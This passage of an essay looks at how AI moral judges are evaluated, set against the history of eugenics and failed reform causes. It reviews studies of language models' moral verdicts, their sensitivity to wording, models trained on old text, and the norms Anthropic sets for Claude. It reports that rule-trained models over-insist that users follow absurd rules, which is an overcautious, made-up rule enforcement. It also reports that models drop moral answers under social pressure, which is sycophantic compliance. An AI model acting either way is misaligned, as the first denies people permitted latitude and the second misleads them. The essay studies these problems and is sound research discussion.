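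Eugenics may have been such an idea. Around 1910 its supporters talked mostly about harm, especially to children who would be born sick and to later generations who would have to support them. Some opponents appealed to God's law, while another, Josiah Wedgwood, appealed to liberty. Nobody measured the argument advantage at the time, but someone who believed the false biology could easily have thought eugenics had the better arguments about harm. A survey like the GSS that began in 1900 and ended with *Fortune*'s poll in 1937 would probably have shown educated Americans leading the public towards sterilization. The GSS itself began in 1972, too late to record the rise of eugenics or most of its fall.

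Recent data also include some changes that few people would call progress, but that anyone who treats a growing view as correct would have to accept. Strimling and colleagues tested their theory on 33 moral issues, using surveys from 94 societies. They measured change in odds, meaning the number of people who hold a view divided by the number who don't. The odds of accepting homosexuality rose by about 90% per decade, enough to take support from 30% to 45%. But the odds of thinking it justifiable to keep money one has found also rose, by about 40% per decade in the 16 countries with data. In 35 countries, the odds of accepting that parents may beat their children rose by about 15% per decade. Support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, although the theory predicted a rise.

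Moral views can spread for reasons other than good arguments. Rehren and Blunden point out that even if a few people reason their way to a moral belief, the rest may adopt it because prestigious people hold it, because the law changes, or because they want to fit in. In Overcoming Bias' *Morally Full Of Ourselves*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that modern people are so much richer than their ancestors that they all unconsciously feel like aristocrats, and that widening moral concern is one way high-status people behave. This idea would be hard to test, but if it is right, the abolition of slavery and the growth of concern for animals reflect our higher incomes more than our moral insight.

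Someone who believes morality is mainly about harm, fairness and liberty can reasonably find the surveys more reassuring, because by those standards people are on the whole moving towards better-supported opinions. A conservative who also cares about loyalty and authority would see the same data as a record of what people have forgotten, and the surveys can't be used to settle which of them is right.

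Surveys also miss the earliest dissenters. Researchers seldom ask about a position that almost nobody holds, so a General Social Survey in the Philadelphia of the 1730s might not have asked about abolishing slavery. By the time a cause gets a survey question, it already has a fair number of supporters, and many other causes probably failed before getting that far.

### Not rare

The surveys give some reason to think that, in the United States since 1972, the moral views of liberals and verbally able people have spread more often than they have collapsed. This is evidence against concluding from eugenics that educated reformers are usually wrong. But reformers were building prisons for solitary confinement in 1830 and boarding schools in 1880, writing sterilization laws in the 1910s and 1920s, and recommending forced sterilization again, for a different reason, in 1968. At almost any time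 in this period, respected and well-meaning people were promoting at least one cause that later generations regarded as a serious wrong. Such causes were not rare, though nobody can say what share of all enlightened causes they made up.

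## What the record implies for testing AI moral judges

Even without a firm base rate, an examiner can work out how much it would matter. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

### A thousand judges

Suppose 1,000 candidates take an agreement test. Fifty are foresighted dissenters, 150 are mistaken dissenters, and 800 hold conventional views. The test covers the issues on which the dissenters disagree with the panel, and 80% of each kind of dissenter fail. Another 5% of the conventional candidates fail because they carelessly miss a few questions.

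| Kind of judge | Candidates | Rejected | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresighted dissenters | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Mistaken dissenters | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Conventional judges | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **200** | **800** |

In this table, the test rejects 40 of the 50 foresighted judges, but they make up only 20% of the 200 judges it rejects. A critic of the test could accurately cite the first result, and a defender the second.

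If the two groups of dissenters swap sizes, so that 150 are foresighted and 50 are mistaken, the test still rejects 200 judges, but 120 of them, or 60%, are foresighted. It still rejects 80% of the foresighted judges, because the test has not changed.

Let F, M and C be the numbers of foresighted, mistaken and conventional judges. The two figures are then:

- share of rejected judges who are foresighted: 0.8F / (0.8F + 0.8M + 0.05C)
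- share of foresighted judges whom the test rejects: 0.8F / F = 0.8

Eugenics, the boarding schools and the Indian sterilization campaign are reasons to think that mistaken dissenters are more common than admirers of reformers suppose. If historians found enough forgotten failures to raise our count of mistaken dissenters from 150 to 450 and cut the number of conventional judges to 500, the foresighted share of the rejected judges would fall from 20% to about 9%. The test would still reject 40 of the 50 foresighted judges. The record of failed causes is therefore good evidence against the view that most rejected judges are ahead of their time, but it doesn't make the test less likely to reject those who are.

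A lower pass mark wouldn't help the examiner tell the dissenters apart, either. If the test failed only 40% of the dissenters, it would reject 20 foresighted judges and 60 mistaken ones, the same one-to-three ratio.

That ratio does matter to someone deciding whether to use the test. With the original numbers, the test rejects three mistaken dissenters for every foresighted one. It is worth using if a mistaken judge does about as much harm as a foresighted one does good, but not if the good is more than three times the harm. Evan Williams might well think it is, since a judge who exposed an ongoing catastrophe would do a great deal of good. But the parents whose children Richard Pratt's supporters sent to boarding school had reason to rate the harm of mistaken reformers just as high.

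### Questions on which everyone agrees

The 80% failure rate assumes that the test asks about the disputed issues, but a test built from settled cases may not. A test built with most of the 1927 panels, for example, would have left out compulsory sterilization. If such a test failed 5% of every group, it would reject only two or three of the 50 foresighted dissenters, but it would also give almost no protection against eugenicists, because it would reject only seven or eight of the 150 mistaken dissenters.

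Many questions in current tests are of this kind. In one item that Machidon and colleagues used, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. In another, someone won't walk the dog today because he walked it yesterday. All the annotators rejected both excuses, and Galton and Chesterton presumably would have too.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, used dilemmas between individuals and left out legal, institutional and political questions to avoid confusing moral judgment with other kinds of judgment. That restriction is sensible for testing a model that gives personal advice. But most of the overturned causes concerned what a state may do to people in its power, so it also excludes the questions on which reformers did the most damage.

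Forced sterilization is now close to a settled case, so an examiner could include it in a test. A model that condemned it would show only that it had learned the verdict of later generations, which it could have found in any history textbook. It is harder to judge the practices that divide people now, and the examiner excludes those from the test.

If an examiner puts disputed questions back in the test and scores them by majority vote, the worry about foresight returns in full. It might be better to report a candidate's answers to those questions without scoring them. A hospital choosing between two candidates in 1927 would then have known that one approved of operating on patients without their consent and the other did not, though it could still have chosen badly.

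### Whether AI systems dissent as reformers do

The dissenters in the historical record were people, who usually have to care about an issue to keep holding an unpopular view of it. That filters out passing whims. Benjamin Lay, for example, kept denouncing slavery for two decades after Quakers in Pennsylvania disowned him in 1738. A model faces no such consequences for disagreeing with the panel, so its answer may have little in common with Lay's.

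Some of the disagreements seem too trivial to suggest either moral insight like Lay's or moral error like Galton's. Machidon and colleagues asked about a man who thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, while Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT did not. The three models disagreed with the majority on about 11% of the items. The annotators agreed with one another about 88% of the time, so the models disagreed with people about as often as people disagreed among themselves.

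Other disagreements depend on the wording. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine leading models in charge of simulated tasks. In one, the model monitors an industrial plant and detects a chemical leak, but has been told to wait for a legal review. They wrote each situation in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact, and ran each version a hundred times at each of five levels of seriousness. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model acted by 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently in all three situations.

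Models can also change their answers under social pressure. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine older models that experts or most people favored a certain answer, without giving a reason. On factual questions, the models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones (40% against 32%). On moral questions, they abandoned answers at the same rate, 37%, whether or not those answers matched the benchmark. This result deserves only modest weight, because before any pressure the models matched the moral benchmark about half the time, no better than chance. Newer models did far better on Machidon and colleagues' questions.

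Before counting a model as a dissenter, an examiner should ask the question in several ways and check whether the answer stays the same. A dissenting answer that changes when someone rephrases the question is not yet a moral position, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is foresighted or mistaken.

AI judges are also less independent of one another than people are. In Machidon and colleagues' study, the three leading models agreed with each other on 91% of verdicts, slightly more than the annotators did. Copies of a single model agree even more, so if a developer certifies a model that dissents and is wrong, every copy makes the same mistake, whereas the errors of a thousand human judges would partly differ. The developer could infer little about that one model even from a reliable base rate for human reformers.

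The human base rate could also be too pessimistic for AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the best current systems are probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human. If he is right, a larger share of these systems' considered disagreements may be foresighted. But Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher also reasoned better than the median human about most things, and they still supported eugenics.

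### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can now examine how a model's moral views depend on the period of its training text. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes a model trained only on English text from before 1931 and, for comparison, one of the same design trained on modern text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists other models whose training text ends in 1913, 1900, 1899 and 1875. These dates span the rise of eugenics, from 1875, when Galton had few followers, to 1931, by which time more than half the American states had sterilization laws.

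In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie and the modern GPT-5.5 complete sentences about twelve moral issues, such as contraception, euthanasia and married women's work, by supplying a verdict and a reason. The models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie called interracial marriage unsuccessful, "because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The researchers chose issues on which people disagree, so the two models probably differ less on morality in general, and they might hardly differ on a test about poisoning and perjury.

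Nobody seems to have published a test of such a model on eugenics, but the same method would work. A researcher could have Talkie complete the sentence "Sterilizing a patient in a state hospital without the patient's consent is" and then answer Machidon and colleagues' questions about toll booths and dogs. If its answers to those questions matched today's annotators' but its completion endorsed the sterilization, Talkie would be an example of a judge that passes a test of settled cases and is wrong about forced sterilizations like Carrie Buck's.

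The experiment would be weaker evidence about what people believed in 1930. Yakura and colleagues compared some of Talkie's answers with old Gallup polls, all taken after 1930, and the answers matched the direction of the polls on only five of eight questions. They warn that such a model extrapolates from what people wrote and libraries preserved, which is not the same as what people thought. Professors and officials published a great deal about sterilization, but hardly anyone published what the patients thought, and American geneticists kept many of their doubts about eugenics out of print. Talkie's answers would therefore resemble those of a panel of published authors.

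A model's answer could also depend on how the question is worded. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When researchers gave one of them a period phrase about "the Jewish question", it produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. When they gave a larger model a neutral opening from a news report, it produced a birth notice. The first result shows that the model had learned the prejudice, but not how often it would express it. Similarly, a model might continue one sentence about sterilization as a eugenics pamphlet and another as a Catholic sermon.

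### Teaching models to follow moral change

*ProgressGym* uses old text for a more ambitious purpose. It aims to build models that keep up with moral change, or even get ahead of it, instead of preserving the opinions of the year they were trained. It further trains a version of Llama 3 on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, then summarizes each version's values from its answers to about 5,100 questions, grouped under 19 headings.

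In one of their challenges, an algorithm sees the values of each century in turn and tries to produce a model whose values are close to those of later centuries. It can follow the latest century or extend the trend. If support for a view had risen from 30% to 40%, for example, a straight-line forecast would predict 50%. The simplest forecasting method did worse than either following the latest century or using a more complicated forecast, though the researchers call all these results exploratory.

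Eugenics would be hard to see in such data because each step is a century long, and eugenics rose and fell in little more than one. Shorter steps could be worse, since an algorithm that extended the trend in educated American opinion between 1890 and 1920 would have forecast growing support for eugenics and adjusted its model to match. The researchers say they assume no direction of moral progress, but their score rewards closeness to later values, so in practice it treats those values as the target.

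The historical versions of Llama 3 are also less historical than Talkie, because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text before it was trained on sixteenth-century text. This may partly explain why, as the researchers acknowledge, the versions reflected the values of their periods only to a limited degree.

### Whether scoring reasons would have caught the eugenicists

The reasons dissenters give may show whether they are foresighted or mistaken, even if their verdicts can't. Snoswell and colleagues found that 33 of the 69 evaluations they surveyed asked models to justify their verdicts, but only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched a reference answer. They want evaluators to pay more attention to the quality of models' reasoning.

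Machidon and colleagues show why reasons matter. They asked annotators and models to pick the principles behind a verdict from a list of ten that included avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. They measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both picked, divided by the number at least one picked. If one judge picks harm and truthfulness and the other picks harm and respect, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is 0.33.

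| Type of question | Two annotators | An annotator and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Excuses for not doing a duty | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The overlap between people and models is low, but only slightly lower than the overlap among people. People and models differed more clearly in how they classified excuses. The annotators most often called an excuse irrelevant to the duty (38% of their answers), while the leading models called excuses morally wrong 57% of the time. In the toll booth case, two of the three annotators thought the theft had nothing to do with the toll, while every model objected to the theft itself. A model that gives the expected verdict for a different reason may disagree with people when the case changes, much as Holmes could have agreed with his critics about quarantine and still ruled against Carrie Buck.

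Kilov and colleagues went further and had people grade the reasoning. They asked six models and some members of the public to do five things with each story:

- pick out the facts that matter morally
- say how much each one matters
- explain why
- reach a conclusion
- say what else they would want to know

In each of two experiments, nearly 600 crowdworkers then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each point. On stories from earlier studies, no model did worse than the public. The researchers then wrote twelve new stories that buried the important facts among irrelevant details, and three of the six models did worse than the public at finding those facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, at −0.35 on a scale where the public stands at zero. This implies its answer would beat one from a member of the public in about 41% of comparisons (1 / (1 + e^0.35) ≈ 0.41). All six models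 are now out of date, and Lazar, who took part in the study, thinks much more highly of their successors.

Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment. Perhaps they have no special skill at such questions, or perhaps the crowdworkers couldn't recognize the skill they have. This is McGrath's problem again, because people who grade moral reasoning have to rely on their own moral reasoning to do so.

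Holmes's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* would have earned mixed marks on the five tasks. He reached a clear conclusion and gave reasons, but he overlooked important facts, such as the defense lawyer's failure to call any witnesses, and showed no interest in learning more about Carrie or her family. Franz Boas would have done much better on the last task, since his main complaint was that eugenicists hadn't found out which traits people inherit.

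A grader would have had to fail some people who rightly opposed sterilization, and to score them below Holmes. Pierce Butler gave no reasons for his dissent, and some of the legislators who voted down Archibald Church's bill may only have feared their constituents.

Supporters of sterilization also knew which reasons would sound moral. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Eugenical Sterilization* (1929), a defense of the practice from two years after the ruling, admitted that early laws had been unpopular because they were meant as punishment, and claimed that newer ones had "higher ethical and moral reasons", including benefit to the patient. On Machidon and colleagues' list, its author could have ticked preventing harm and doing good, while Josiah Wedgwood would have ticked freedom. The list would have shown where they disagreed, but a grader would still have had to decide which principle should take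 priority.

The result would therefore have depended heavily on the graders. When crowdworkers judge the reasoning, the test measures agreement about which reasons are good rather than agreement about verdicts. Crowdworkers in 1927 who believed Sidney Webb's figures would have been impressed by an answer that cited them.

Libert and colleagues avoid the problem by testing models without an answer key. They check whether a model gives the same verdict when only the wording changes, whether its verdicts move in one direction as the stakes rise, and whether it acts predictably. They also check that it never chooses an option that everyone involved likes less than another permitted one. They describe these conditions as minimum requirements, not a target. Harry Laughlin might have met all of them, since he recommended sterilization consistently and would presumably have recommended it more firmly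 the worse he thought a family's heredity was.

A better question would give the candidate the evidence. An examiner could describe Carrie Buck's trial and mention, among many dull details, that one expert had never met her and that her lawyer called no witnesses. In a second version, the evidence about her heredity could be sound. A candidate who objects only to the first version has found the factual error, while one who objects to both shares Wedgwood's view of liberty. This pair of questions would have separated many eugenicists from their critics. But Buchanan argues that most supporters of eugenics took the biology on trust, and an examiner who did the same would not have thought to write the first version.

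### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Lazar argues that no list of rules can cover every situation an AI agent will meet, so developers have to rely on its judgment and character. Anthropic relies on both in its constitution for Claude, but asks Claude to behave conventionally even when it disagrees. It also asks Claude to suspect its own reasoning, however convincing it seems, if the conclusion seriously conflicts with values most people share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation.

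That rule would have ruled out the argument behind the French petitions, which was that if thirteen-year-olds can be held responsible for crimes, they can also consent to sex. It would also have ruled out the German case for killing disabled patients. Benjamin Lay would have fared better under it than under an agreement test, because he didn't have to reject any of these basic values to oppose slavery. His neighbors already thought kidnapping and cruelty were wrong, and he wanted them to apply that view to slaves. A rule about broad values therefore rejects fewer dissenters who later prove right than a test that scores verdicts on particular customs.

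The rule would have been much less useful against compulsory sterilization. Holmes considered the operation a small sacrifice, not abuse, so he could have checked his conclusion against a list of shared values without noticing a conflict.

Conventional behavior can also be dangerous when the convention is bad. Lazar reports that training models to obey rules has made them too prone to insist that users obey rules, including absurd and unjust ones. Such a model at the Virginia Colony might have told a reluctant nurse to follow the board's orders. Claude's constitution, by contrast, lets Claude object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong.

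Letting an AI judge refuse but not act on its own makes its mistaken dissent less dangerous. Eugenicists, prison reformers and the founders of boarding schools all needed to act on people without their consent, which a judge limited to speaking and refusing can't do. Under the same limits, an opponent of slavery could still refuse to return a runaway. Refusal can also do harm, as when a doctor won't treat a patient, but it would have prevented more of the wrongs in this history than it caused.

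An agreement test marks a model down for saying that the panel is wrong, whether or not the model would ever act on that opinion. To find out whether it would, an examiner would have to watch what the model does, and Snoswell and colleagues found that only two of 69 evaluations let a model act in a situation that changed in response.
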